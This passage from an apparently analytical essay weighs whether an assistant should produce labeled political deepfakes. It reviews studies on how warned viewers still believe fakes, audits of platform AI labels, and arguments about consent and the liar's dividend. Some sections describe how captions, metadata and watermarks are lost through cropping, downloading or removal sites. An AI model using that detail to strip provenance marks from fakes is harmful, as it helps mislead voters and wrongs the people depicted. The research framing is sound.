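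The ratings in the first experiment fit this reading. People who agreed that the video was fake thought Carter just as guilty as the other warned viewers did, which would be strange if they were all treating the video as evidence. But there were only 23 other warned viewers, so the match could be due to chance. Clark and Lewandowsky reply that the participants' written explanations discuss the evidence and its credibility, and that none suggests confusion about the layers. However, a typical explanation, "He admitted that he took the money", is also what someone answering about the story would write. The effect of the warning supports their view better. If everyone had been answering about the story, a notice that the video was fake should have made little difference, but it made a large one. Some participants probably treated the task as fiction and others did not, and the experiments cannot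 separate the two groups.

The design may also exaggerate the effect by excluding viewers who stopped listening because they had been warned the video was fake. To stay in the sample, viewers of the fake had to know where Carter says he hid the money, which he reveals in the closing seconds. The two Carter experiments excluded 78 people for failing this check.

A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), has since repeated the main result. The team, which includes both Clark and Lewandowsky, ran two experiments with 1,250 people in the UK in each. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run that badly injured a woman. The briefing included a public statement by a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the dangerous road and promised that the police would catch the culprit. The control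 group read only the briefing. Everyone else also watched a fake podcast clip, less than a minute long, in which a woman says she saw the driver's face and that it was Whittaker.

Before watching the clip, half of its viewers spent at least five seconds reading a warning that the video was a flagged deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false". This was more explicit than the warning about Carter, which did not mention whether his confession was true. The Whittaker warning clearly lowered belief in his guilt and accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in guilt scores among those who saw the clip. But warned viewers still thought him guiltier than the control group did.

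The researchers had also expected people to trust the witness less, and so discount her more, if she spoke with an Indian accent. But British participants found the clip more reliable with the Indian accent than with a British one, perhaps because flaws in AI speech are easier to hear in a familiar accent.

The second experiment varied the witness's reputation. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with several fraud convictions. Even people who read the warning and heard about the fraud convictions thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did. Together, the warning and the convictions only halved the clip's effect, compared with the clip of the respected doctor without a warning. The warning also made less difference when the witness was introduced as a fraudster, presumably because viewers already believed her less. Oddly, her reputation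 affected guilt ratings more than the warning did, although it should not matter to anyone who accepts that the interview is fake.

Samples this large make chance an implausible explanation for the result. Whittaker is fictional, like Carter, so that problem remains. The word "likely" in the warning also gave careful readers a reason to keep some suspicion. Together, the five experiments show that people who have seen a plain warning keep a substantial part of the belief that an unlabeled fake would give them. They show less clearly how much of that belief remains in someone who is certain that the clip is fake.

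### Liking a real politician less

In 2021 a team led by Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, showed over 3,000 adults fakes of two real politicians rather than invented ones. The results were published in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), and Petrova (2026) describes them in detail in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

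Americans saw a fake video of the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appearing to sympathize with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants. Others watched a genuine address instead. The researchers questioned participants at the start, two days later and three days after that. Some participants read tips on spotting fabricated news before the video, and others read a fact-check straight after it.

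In both countries, people found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, because people who already disliked them could hardly think worse of them. The fakes did not change people's broader political views, so Pelosi's apparent sympathy for the rioters did not win them any support. The fact-checks made people believe the videos less but did not restore the politicians' reputations. The tips had almost no effect.

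These viewers doubted the clips, which is not the same as knowing they were fake. A supporter who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Pelosi really defended the rioters has some reason to like her less. The fact-checks may also have missed the most important point, that Pelosi never made the statements in the videos. According to Petrova, they refuted those statements one by one. Showing that a claim is false does little for Pelosi's reputation if the reader still suspects she made it. A caption such as "This never happened" addresses that suspicion more directly.

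Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a more hopeful result in an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos that suggested a scandal involving sex, corruption or prejudice substantially harmed an innocent politician, worsening viewers' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, whether the maker had used AI or cruder editing. But a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it.

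It is unclear why Dan's fact-checks worked and the Dutch team's did not. One possibility is that a scandal is a factual allegation, so voters who turned against a politician over it lose their reason once it is shown to be false. An ugly speech may give people something to dislike even if they never quite believed it. If so, a good correction might undo most of the harm from request A, which is closer to Dan's scandals. However, the caption in request A is much shorter than a fact-check and does not discuss the evidence.

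Other work supports the Dutch finding that a clip can do harm without being credible. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) describes an experiment in which 802 people saw the same false message about a politician as a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a genuine video in a false context. Viewers did not find the deepfake credible, but it still gave them a false impression and worsened their view of the politician. Studies of labels that measure only a clip's credibility will miss these effects.

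### Why a known fake still has an effect

Continued influence long predates deepfakes. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research on jurors, whose verdicts can reflect inadmissible evidence even after a judge has told them to disregard it. A common explanation is that people understand an event by building a mental model of what happened and why. If a correction removes part of the model without replacing it, it leaves a gap. People find the gap uncomfortable, so they keep using the old information.

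Spearing and colleagues apply this explanation to their results. Their briefing describes a crash and a driver who fled, but does not identify the driver. The clip points to Whittaker, and the warning discredits the clip without naming anyone else, so a participant who wants to know who hit the woman has only Whittaker to suspect. The explanation fits the John Carter case less well, because participants had no unanswered question before they saw him in the bar.

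If this is right, the governor's fake confession would do more harm where voters already have an unanswered question, such as why a large contract went to the governor's friend. A label might also work better if it explained why someone might have made the fake, and Spearing and colleagues suggest testing such warnings. But an assistant usually does not know the user's motive, and a user who hopes to mislead people has no reason to reveal it.

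Vividness is another possible explanation. A man confessing on camera is easier to picture and remember than a sentence claiming that he confessed, and people may rely on what comes to mind easily. Dan's experiment supports this, since text-only fakes did not do the damage that videos did. But other studies have not found video especially powerful. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment with damaging invented stories about two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, in which fake video was not consistently more effective than plain text.

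Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Barari and colleagues asked how credible the fakes were, while Dan asked how people felt about the politician and whether they would vote for them. A video could be no more believable than a paragraph and still have a stronger effect on how people feel about the politician.

Association would explain such a feeling without any belief. A viewer who sees a politician's face together with something ugly may transfer some of the ugliness to the politician, much as people go off a food they ate before falling ill. *Deepfake smiles matter less* offers some evidence of this from reactions to faces, measured partly through brain activity. When people presumed that a face was a deepfake, an angry expression affected them much as it would on a real face, but a smile had less emotional effect. The study concludes that negative content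 may keep its force after it is exposed as fake, whereas positive content may lose much of it. The study tested only facial expressions, but if the pattern holds for speeches, a caption would weaken the candidate's friendly Spanish message in request D more than the confession in request A.

Association explains the Dutch team's results well, since a feeling that does not rest on a belief would survive a fact-check and could fade within days. There is other evidence that feelings and beliefs about politicians can change separately. *Does truth matter to voters?* describes an earlier experiment in which refuting four of Donald Trump's statements made people believe them less but did not change their feelings towards him or their intention to vote for him.

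Association explains the results for Carter and Whittaker less easily, because those participants were asked whether the men were guilty, not whether they liked them. They might have found the men unpleasant and judged them guilty for that reason, or the mental-model explanation might be correct. Some viewers may also have reasoned that nobody would bother to fake a confession by an innocent man. This is a poor inference, since an innocent man's confession is the kind someone would need to fake, but a viewer who believes the label can still make it.

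### Lasting effects and familiar faces

In the Dutch team's follow-up surveys, most of the damage to viewers' opinions of Pelosi and Buma had gone by the end of the week, which gives the argument some support. If a labeled fake makes people like a governor slightly less for a few days of a campaign that lasts months, the harm is small.

The passage of time is less reassuring when a clip appears in the last days before a vote or when people see it repeatedly. When Americans saw the Pelosi video twice, it damaged her reputation more, although they did not find it more believable. Time may also help less with beliefs than with feelings. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study of fake news in which warnings helped only briefly before partisan bias returned. A viewer who remembers the confession longer than the caption would end up misinformed by a clip that did not mislead them at first. Neither Clark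 and Lewandowsky's experiments nor those of Spearing and colleagues followed people beyond a single session, so it is unknown how long warned viewers kept thinking that Carter or Whittaker was guilty.

Real candidates may also be better protected than invented ones. Participants knew Carter only from a brief introduction and a minute of video, whereas voters have usually seen a governor in the news for years. Spearing and colleagues think that warnings may work better when a fake clearly contradicts what a well-known person has said or done before. People probably found it easier to doubt the fakes of Pelosi and Buma because these contradicted the politicians' public positions.

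By contrast, the public record wouldn't contradict a faked confession of bribery, because a corrupt governor would try to look honest. Voters who already dislike the governor may find the clip easy to believe. Candidates for minor offices are even more vulnerable, since many voters know them no better than the participants knew Carter. The experiments with invented officials may therefore be a fair guide to local races, even if they exaggerate the effect on famous politicians.

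### Attack ads and cartoons

Defenders of the argument reply that political persuasion often works on people who are not deceived, a point that does not depend on the details of any experiment. An attack ad may use ominous music and an unflattering photograph, and a cartoonist may draw a governor carrying sacks of money. Nobody thinks the sacks are real, but the drawing can still make readers trust the governor less. If it is wrong to influence people who know a scene is invented, most political cartoons are wrong, and an assistant should refuse to draw them.

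Many political deepfakes, like cartoons, are made to influence people who know what they are watching. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* analyzed a database of political deepfakes, with particular attention to the 2024 US presidential election, and found that most were not meant to mislead. Some were absurd jokes, some argued for a cause or taught people about deepfakes, and many tried to make a candidate look good.

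The reply succeeds against an objection based only on how much viewers like Pelosi. Her opponents try every day, by legitimate means, to make people like her less, so a temporary drop in affection for her cannot be enough to make a labeled clip wrong. Someone who still thinks the video wronged her needs another reason, such as her right to decide how others use her face and voice.

The reply is weaker against the findings on guilt. A cartoon of a governor with sacks of money usually comments on an accusation that is already public, and a reader can ask what evidence there is for it. The confession in request A invents both the accusation and the evidence. If Clark and Lewandowsky are right, some viewers will read the caption, agree that the clip is fake, and still think the governor takes bribes. An honest attack ad would not mislead viewers this way, because it would need some real fact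 to build on. A dishonest ad might, but that is a reason to object to the ad, not to allow the clip.

This response also applies to request F, in which a cartoon governor makes the same baseless confession. Whether A is worse than F for viewers who know both are fake depends on how much realism adds to the damage. Dan found that videos did damage and text did not, which suggests that realism adds something, but Barari and colleagues' results suggest that it may add little. The most direct test would show people the same confession as a realistic video and as a cartoon, both with a notice that it never happened, and then ask whether the governor takes bribes. None of the experiments on Carter, Palmer or Whittaker included a cartoon. If both versions convinced equally many people of the governor's guilt, anyone who rejects A because of continued influence would have to reject F for the same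 reason.

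## Whether labels survive reposting

Clark and Lewandowsky made sure that all their warned participants saw the warning. Premise 3 assumes that members of the public who see the clip will also see the label. But New York University's study of campaign ads showed that people can miss a notice that is there. The premise can also fail if the label is gone by the time the clip reaches the viewer.

Suppose the assistant makes the governor's confession with the caption "AI-generated" in every frame. The user downloads the clip, perhaps edits it, and uploads it to a social media service. Strangers then copy it to other services.

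### Downloading and editing

A newly generated clip can have a caption, provenance metadata in the file, and an invisible watermark in the picture or sound. How many of these marks it has depends on the company and sometimes on the product. When OpenAI released its Sora 2 video model on 30 September 2025, its app put a visible logo on clips and Content Credentials in the files. The version for software developers added neither, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), and subscribers to the "pro" plan could download some videos without the logo. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product in April 2026, according to an update to its *Sora 2 is here* (2025), but developers could still use the model. A clip that researchers made with the model in September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop* had Content Credentials but no visible logo.

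Provenance metadata is usually the first mark to disappear. Mantzarlis found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to a different platform removed the metadata many services look for. The conversions and screenshots that OpenAI warns about can have the same effect, and people do all of these things without meaning to hide anything. A screenshot is a new file that records only what was on the screen, so it doesn't include the old file's metadata. An invisible watermark often survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture.

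A caption is part of the picture, so it stays in the clip through compression, screen recording and private messaging unless someone cuts it off or covers it. But people often crop videos for innocent reasons. Filling a vertical phone screen (9:16) with the middle of a widescreen clip (16:9) keeps less than a third of its width, which cuts off a caption in the bottom right corner, where the NRSC put its own. Trimming a clip can also remove notices that appear only at the beginning or end, but not a caption that stays up throughout.

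Audio loses its label more easily, because anyone who copies only the governor's voice from the video leaves the caption behind. In request C, the rival's cloned voice may have no picture, so the only label listeners could notice is a spoken one, which is lost if someone cuts the first few seconds.

Other people remove visible marks on purpose. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported that within days of Sora 2's release, about half a dozen websites were offering to remove its logo. The outlet tried three, and each did so in seconds with no obvious trace. Farid, the digital forensics specialist who missed the NRSC's caption, called this predictable, because the same thing had happened with earlier models within hours. One AI-generated video with no logo, of a woman proposing to a stranger on a train, had almost 5 million likes on TikTok, and many commenters thought it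 was real.

A large caption across the governor's chest should be harder than Sora's small logo to remove without damaging the picture, though 404 Media did not test one. Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, told the outlet that a visible mark was "the bare minimum", and neither she nor Farid thought the removal tools were a reason to stop using one. Even if a mark deters only lazy or careless people, it still protects the viewers they would have misled.

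The different marks also tend to fail together. Cropping out the caption means saving a new file, which may no longer contain the metadata. In that case, the service receives a confession without the caption or the metadata its software would have used to add a label, and perhaps only the invisible watermark remains. Mantzarlis found that cropping stopped platforms from labeling AI content.

Losing the caption matters more in some of the six requests than in others. The Spanish message in request D is still one the candidate approved, and the classroom fake in request E can mislead the public only if it leaves the classroom. In request F, viewers can tell from the drawing that they are not watching a recording, even if the caption is cropped out. Request A depends most on the caption, because without it the clip is an ordinary deepfake of a governor admitting to a crime.

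### What platforms do with an upload

A platform label could replace a missing caption. The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 with a single clip made in the Sora app. Its reporters checked that the file's Content Credentials included "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", then posted the clip to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped out the Content Credentials. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real. It added "Altered or synthetic content" to the description, which viewers see only if they click through, and did not mention AI.

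Indicator, the publication about digital deception that Mantzarlis writes for, measured how often platforms label AI content. For its first audit, also in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Only 169 (33 percent) were correctly labeled. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. TikTok labeled videos from its own AI tool but none from anyone else's, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labeling as a work in progress.

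Indicator repeated the test in 2026 on the same five platforms, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether an item was labeled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform. One reason for missing labels seemed to be that Meta was not adding Content Credentials to media made on its meta.ai site, although it sits on the steering committee of the group behind the standard.

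The most recent test is in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026 the researchers asked ten AI tools for a "hyperrealistic" image and video of a person walking down the street. They uploaded the 17 resulting files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube. After 24 hours, 36 of the 59 uploads (61 percent) had a label.

| Platform | Share labeled, Indicator, 2026 | Share labeled, *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 |
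| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Instagram's jump is hard to interpret. Instagram may have improved its detection in the meantime, and the upload method may also matter, as Indicator found. The difference in tools does not explain the jump, because in September Instagram labeled all five files from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. The sample of 17 files from a single account is also small.

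Missing marks explain little of the failure in September, since 15 of the 17 files had machine-readable marks when the researchers uploaded them. The clip from OpenAI's Sora 2 model, the closest to the one in the Washington Post's test, contained Content Credentials. Instagram and X labeled it, but TikTok and YouTube did not. Google's Gemini was the only tool whose files got a label on every platform. An assistant's company can therefore improve the odds of a label by marking its files thoroughly, but it cannot make a platform act on the marks. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who has helped lead work on the standard, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms often read the data for internal purposes without displaying it to users.

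Platforms also tend to look for marks attached to the file, which are the easiest to lose. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found nine platforms that say they detect AI content from signatures that a tool adds when it makes the file, such as metadata and Content Credentials. Few do more than add a label when a user breaks the disclosure rules.

The testers also left the marks in place, whereas someone who wants voters to believe the governor's confession has good reason to remove them. The rates in the table therefore probably overstate how often platforms would label a clip after someone had deliberately removed its marks.

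### What changed in 2026

Most of YouTube's AI labels were easy to miss until 2026. Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, examined more than 12,000 videos from TikTok and YouTube Shorts and found most YouTube labels in places such as the expanded description. In May 2026 YouTube moved its label for realistic AI content to just below the player on long videos and onto the picture itself on Shorts, according to the company's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*.

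YouTube also began labeling videos that its own software identifies as realistic AI content, even if the uploader has not declared it. This could catch a clip that has lost its metadata. In the September test, YouTube labeled a video from the company Luma that had no machine-readable mark, probably because of the new software. But it missed the Sora clip and one from xAI's Grok, both of which had Content Credentials.

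Uploaders who think YouTube has mislabeled a video can change the label themselves, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or its Content Credentials show that AI generated all of it. The label on the governor's confession would therefore be permanent only if its Content Credentials had survived downloading and editing. Otherwise, the uploader could tell YouTube that the clip was genuine.

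On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID to images and that its products now conformed to the C2PA standard, which gives platforms a trusted way to read OpenAI's Content Credentials and pass them on. In July it let organizations build its checks into their own software, so a newsroom or platform could test files automatically. In the September test, four months after the announcement, TikTok still labeled neither the image nor the video from OpenAI's tools.

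Checking a file has also become easier. In October 2025, according to the Washington Post, neither OpenAI nor Google offered the public a tool for detecting its invisible watermarks. On 7 October 2026 Google opened a standalone detector, which *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes as covering content from Google's AI and its industry partners' tools. It works on images and videos and will support Apple's models "soon", according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). OpenAI lists images, audio files and PDFs as formats for its own checker, but not video.

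A journalist who receives the governor's confession with its caption cropped out now has a better chance of proving that AI made it. This matters for premise 3 only if the people who saw the clip learn that AI made it, and a correction in the next day's newspaper reaches few of them.

### Copies of copies

Whether a platform label survives depends first on how people share the post. The label can stay if they use the platform's own sharing button. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) reports that European Commission guidelines on elections recommend keeping the label when users share content on the same platform. If a user downloads the clip and uploads it to another platform, the label doesn't carry over, and that platform has to detect the AI content itself.

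The researchers in the September test downloaded their own posts wherever the platforms allowed it and checked the files again. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers could read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the files in a form that other services' software could detect. If the governor's clip got a label on TikTok, a second platform could detect from the file that AI was involved. If the clip came from another platform, the file would often carry only the caption and perhaps an invisible watermark.

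The same study also measured how often deepfakes on the four platforms carried labels. In late August 2026 the researchers collected 10,722 posts by searching for words such as "war", "trump" and "politician", along with terms related to AI. They examined 500 of these for deepfakes as the EU defines them, a broader definition than the one used here because it includes realistic fakes of places and events. Among the 400 posts from the searches on risky subjects they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 had a platform label. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

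They also recorded marks inside the picture, which is the closest thing to data on captions. Of the 141 posts they judged to be AI-generated or computer-rendered, 31 had a visible mark, such as a logo or a line of text about AI. In 14 of those, the mark was just a small Gemini symbol in the bottom right corner, which many viewers would not recognize as a label. On-screen labels were uncommon, and they were seldom the only disclosure, since all but 6 of the 31 posts also had a platform label or mentioned AI in their text.

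These numbers do not show how many of the other 110 posts once had a caption, since their makers may never have added one or somebody may have removed it. Measuring how well captions survive would mean releasing captioned clips and following every copy, which none of these audits did. The evidence supports only the more modest conclusion that a caption will usually survive casual sharing but often not survive someone who wants it gone.

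### A worked example

The second of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments makes it possible to estimate what partial labeling would mean for the governor. There, 86.5 percent of unwarned viewers judged John Carter guilty because of the fake confession, compared with 47.1 percent of those who had read a specific warning. If *s* is the share of an audience that sees a label, and the label works as well as that warning, the share of the whole audience that judges him guilty is:

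86.5 − 39.4 × *s* percent

Suppose viewers see labels at the rate Indicator's posts received them in its first audit, 169 of 516. About a third of the audience would then see a label, and 74 percent of the whole audience would still judge the man guilty. Even if everyone saw the label, 47 percent would judge him guilty. Measured against the control group, a label that reaches a third of viewers removes only about a sixth of the fake's effect.

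| Assumption | Share of viewers who see a label | Share who judge him guilty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 0% | 87% |
| Platforms label as in Indicator's first audit | 33% | 74% |
| Platforms label as in the September 2026 test | 61% | 62% |
| The same, but 37% overlook the label | 38% | 71% |
| Nine in ten copies keep the caption, but 37% overlook it | 57% | 64% |
| Everyone sees the label | 100% | 47% |

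The fifth row is the closest to request A, because the user is offering a caption, while the audits measured platform labels. The nine in ten figure is an assumption, chosen to favor the argument. The 37 percent is the highest share of participants in the New York University study who did not recall the notice. That share would be lower for a large caption that stays up throughout and higher for one like the NRSC's.

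The estimate is rough. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning came before the video and explained what a deepfake is, so it was probably stronger than two words in the corner of a frame, and a real caption would leave more people convinced than the table suggests. Carter is fictional, though, and voters who know their governor well might doubt even an unlabeled confession.

The groups were also small. The warned group had only 34 people, so the true figure for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 63 percent. That uncertainty alone would put the 74 percent figure between 68 and 79 percent.

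The share of posts that are labeled can also differ from the share of viewers who see a label, because a few copies of a clip usually get most of the views. Far more people will see the label than the average suggests if the most popular copy of the confession keeps its caption, and far fewer will if someone has cropped it out. An uploader who wants people to believe the clip will try to make the cropped copy spread.

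## Objections that do not depend on deception

Suppose every copy of the governor's fake confession keeps its caption, every viewer reads it, and nobody ends up thinking that the governor took a bribe. If premise 1 is true and deception is the only thing wrong with a fake, then nothing is wrong with this clip and the assistant may make it.

Some philosophers who write about deepfakes think the main danger is a loss of knowledge, which a good label might prevent. Others think a fake can wrong the person it shows even if it fools nobody.

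### What fakes do to knowledge

The philosopher Don Fallis notes in *Seeing is not believing* that people need sources of information they can trust without much checking. Seeing something yourself is one, and video is often the next best. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), he worries that videos will carry less information once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make.

A recording is informative because it would be unlikely to exist if the event had not happened. Suppose a voter gives a probability *p* to the governor having privately admitted to a bribe. Let *r* be the chance that a real recording surfaces if the governor did, and *f* the chance that a convincing fake surfaces if the governor did not. A voter who then sees a recording should believe it with probability

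*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose *p* is 1 percent and *r* is 10 percent. If only a film studio could make the fake, *f* might be 1 in 100,000, and the voter can be 99 percent sure that the recording is real. If anyone can make one and *f* rises to 1 in 100, the same recording should leave the voter only 9 percent sure. A genuine recording has then stopped being good evidence, even if no fake has ever given the voter a false belief. *Real Fakes* concludes more generally that fakes can interfere with knowledge even where they leave true beliefs alone.

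Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, is more concerned with how recordings affect what people say. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie directly, as when the White House tapes showed that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry. More often, she argues, recordings work indirectly. Politicians know that somebody in the room probably has a phone out, so they have a reason to describe events honestly even if they are not honest people. Rini calls this function an "epistemic backstop", and she thinks the greatest danger of deepfakes is that people will learn to distrust all recordings and lose that backstop.

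One objection is that people have known for decades that photographs can be doctored, and public life has survived. Rini replies that video with sound grips people more than photographs do. She adds that a second recording used to strongly support a doubtful first one, but software can now produce the second as easily as the first. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disagrees with both Fallis and Rini, arguing that whether people believe a fake is a complicated matter and need not depend on its technical quality.

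On these accounts, premise 1 is too narrow, since a fake can do damage without making anyone believe anything false. A defender can repair it by saying that a fake is wrong because it deprives people of knowledge. Labels address that harm rather well. In the calculation above, *f* counts only fakes that could pass for recordings, so a fake confession raises it if the caption is cropped out but not if everyone reads the caption. If Fallis and Rini have described the whole problem, a label that stayed on would solve nearly all of it.

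### Using someone's face and voice

Labels probably do not remove every objection to synthetic media of politicians. Rini quotes a Reddit user who asked in January 2018 for a sexual deepfake of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, to protest reports that he had ordered the killing of gay people. "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done," the user wrote. The user did not expect the video to deceive anyone. Yet few people would want an assistant to make such a video for anyone who agreed to label it, even though Kadyrov is an unpleasant politician.

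Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that damage to reputation cannot fully explain why a deepfake wrongs the person it shows. A sexual deepfake made without consent would wrong that person even if nobody else ever saw it. On her account, whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. A label can prevent the deception, but it does not address the person's objection or the maker's intent.

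De Ruiter's argument for giving consent this much weight has two parts. The first is Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends, which a maker does by using someone's likeness against their will. But that principle covers any use of a person against their will, so to explain what is special about a face and a voice, de Ruiter turns to the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people are their bodies more than they have them. Others recognize us and form their idea of us through our faces and voices, so someone who manipulates a realistic copy of them interferes with how others form their idea of who we are. She cites women who found themselves in sexual deepfakes, one of whom said that the victim desperately wants to say "That's not me!"

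De Ruiter derives a right to digital self-representation from this. It forbids only highly realistic footage that shows people in ways they would object to. People cannot otherwise dictate how others represent them. The right does not cover novels, cartoons or ordinary films, because they do not rework data from a real person's face or voice.

James Ravi Kirkpatrick's *Deepfakes at face value* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It holds that a deepfake can be wrong without causing harm, because people have a legitimate interest in authority over how others use their image. The two views seem to differ on flattering deepfakes. If a supporter makes a realistic clip of the governor giving a better speech than the governor ever gave, the governor may not object, so de Ruiter's test could allow it, but on a view based on authority the supporter should still have asked.

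The usual reply is that politicians consent to such portrayals by running for office, since they know that comedians will imitate them and opponents will ridicule them. This reply has some merit, because voters need to be able to criticize the people who hold power over them, and a rule that let governors veto unwelcome portrayals would protect those who need it least. De Ruiter's test, applied literally, gives governors that veto over realistic footage. Most governors would object to the musical sketch in request B, and some would object to the teacher's fake in request E.

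But the reply is weaker than its defenders need. Candidates arguably accept the usual treatment of candidates, but until recently that did not include footage of them appearing to say things a stranger had typed. Someone watching an impersonator sees another person doing an impression. The Kadyrov request also shows that running for office is not consent to everything. A defender might say that sexual content is a special case, and perhaps it is, but that concedes that a fully labeled fake can be wrong, so premise 1 is false as a general claim. The remaining question is which political fakes resemble the sexual ones enough to be wrong for the same reason.

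An invented confession to a crime seems to me closer to them than a silly song does, because it uses the governor's own face to incriminate the governor. The veto also restricts the critic little in this case. A user who wants to call the governor corrupt can have the cartoon in request F, which de Ruiter's right doesn't cover because nobody could mistake it for footage. Her account therefore gives a reason to treat A and F differently even if both leave viewers equally suspicious of the governor. An objection based on continued influence would then have to treat them alike.

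### Putting words in a candidate's mouth

Derrick Van Orden's videos of Rebecca Cooke raise a different complaint, which is more about the words put in her mouth than her appearance. In one of several he posted in the summer of 2026, the fake Cooke says "Let the peasants eat cake", and in another she says there is a "100 percent chance" that she has just voted for two Communists. Her lawyers singled out the 4 August clip about corruption, in which the fake Cooke also promises free healthcare to everyone in the country illegally. Lehr (2026), in *Cooke Campaign Demands Van Orden Stop Using AI Deepfake Attack Ads*, quotes their letter of 30 September, in which they call this "pure fiction" and suggest that Van Orden risks liability for defamation. He responded with an AI-generated duck shouting "Cease and desist!"

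X, where Van Orden posted these clips, adds small print saying that its Grok tool made the video, but UpNorthNews' *Van Orden mocks state law against using AI deepfakes* reports no label on the images themselves. When reporters asked about another clip, in which a fake Cooke calls herself "the Anointed One", his campaign pointed to X's disclaimer and called the video satire, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *AI Deepfakes Hit Wisconsin's Most Competitive Congressional Race* (2026).

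The lawyers' letter mostly fits premise 1. It accuses Van Orden of trying to fool voters into believing Cooke said something she did not, and a caption would answer that accusation if everyone read it. Cooke's own complaint, that he was "putting words in my mouth", would still apply, and so would criticism from Peter Loge, who directs a project on ethics and political communication at George Washington University. He told Wisconsin Public Radio that, whatever the technology, "you shouldn't make stuff up about your challenger", and that voters should be hearing about the candidates' records and their positions on issues like immigration and farm policy. Invented words take time and attention away from real ones, and the candidate then has to spend more of both on denials.

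I don't think this is a strong objection to a labeled clip on its own. Plenty of ordinary attack ads don't tell voters anything about farm policy either, and a candidate's opponents have never owed her a fair summary of her views. Cooke could also answer, and did. CBS News' *Rebecca Cooke defeats GOP Rep. Derrick Van Orden* (2026) reported that she won the seat in November, although we can't tell from one result how many votes the clips moved in either direction.

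The objection is stronger when the invented words sound like a policy. No sensible viewer thinks that a candidate's platform is to commit as much corruption as possible, but some politicians do support versions of free healthcare for people in the country illegally. A viewer who knows that AI made the clip may still take the healthcare line as a fair paraphrase of Cooke's position, although Walker reported that Cooke's campaign says she rejects the positions in the video. An "AI-generated" label does not correct this mistake, because viewers learn from it only that Cooke did not say the line, not whether she agrees with it.

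A label marking a clip as synthetic does not tell viewers who wrote the words. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson, whose idea De Ruiter discusses, call this problem "persona plagiarism". The maker of a deepfake credits their own words to someone else, which is the reverse of ordinary plagiarism. An ordinary attack ad claiming that Cooke wants free healthcare for everyone has a narrator and a sponsor, whom voters can hold responsible for the claim. In the fake, Cooke seems to make the claim against herself. A caption reading "Words written by the Van Orden campaign" would fix much of this, but it would also spoil the effect, and a user who asked an assistant for the clip would probably not want it.

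### Doubting what is real

The liar's dividend, the ability of liars to dismiss real recordings as fake, does not depend on anyone believing a fake. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, the legal scholars who named it, expected it to grow as the public learned how convincing fakes could be. An early case in Gabon was similar. President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke and been out of public view for months when a video of him appeared in late 2018. Some opponents said it was machine-generated. Rini thinks it probably was not, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

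*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* analyzed tweets about deepfakes from the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and found that much of the misinformation consisted of people calling genuine footage fake. Some users believed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them.

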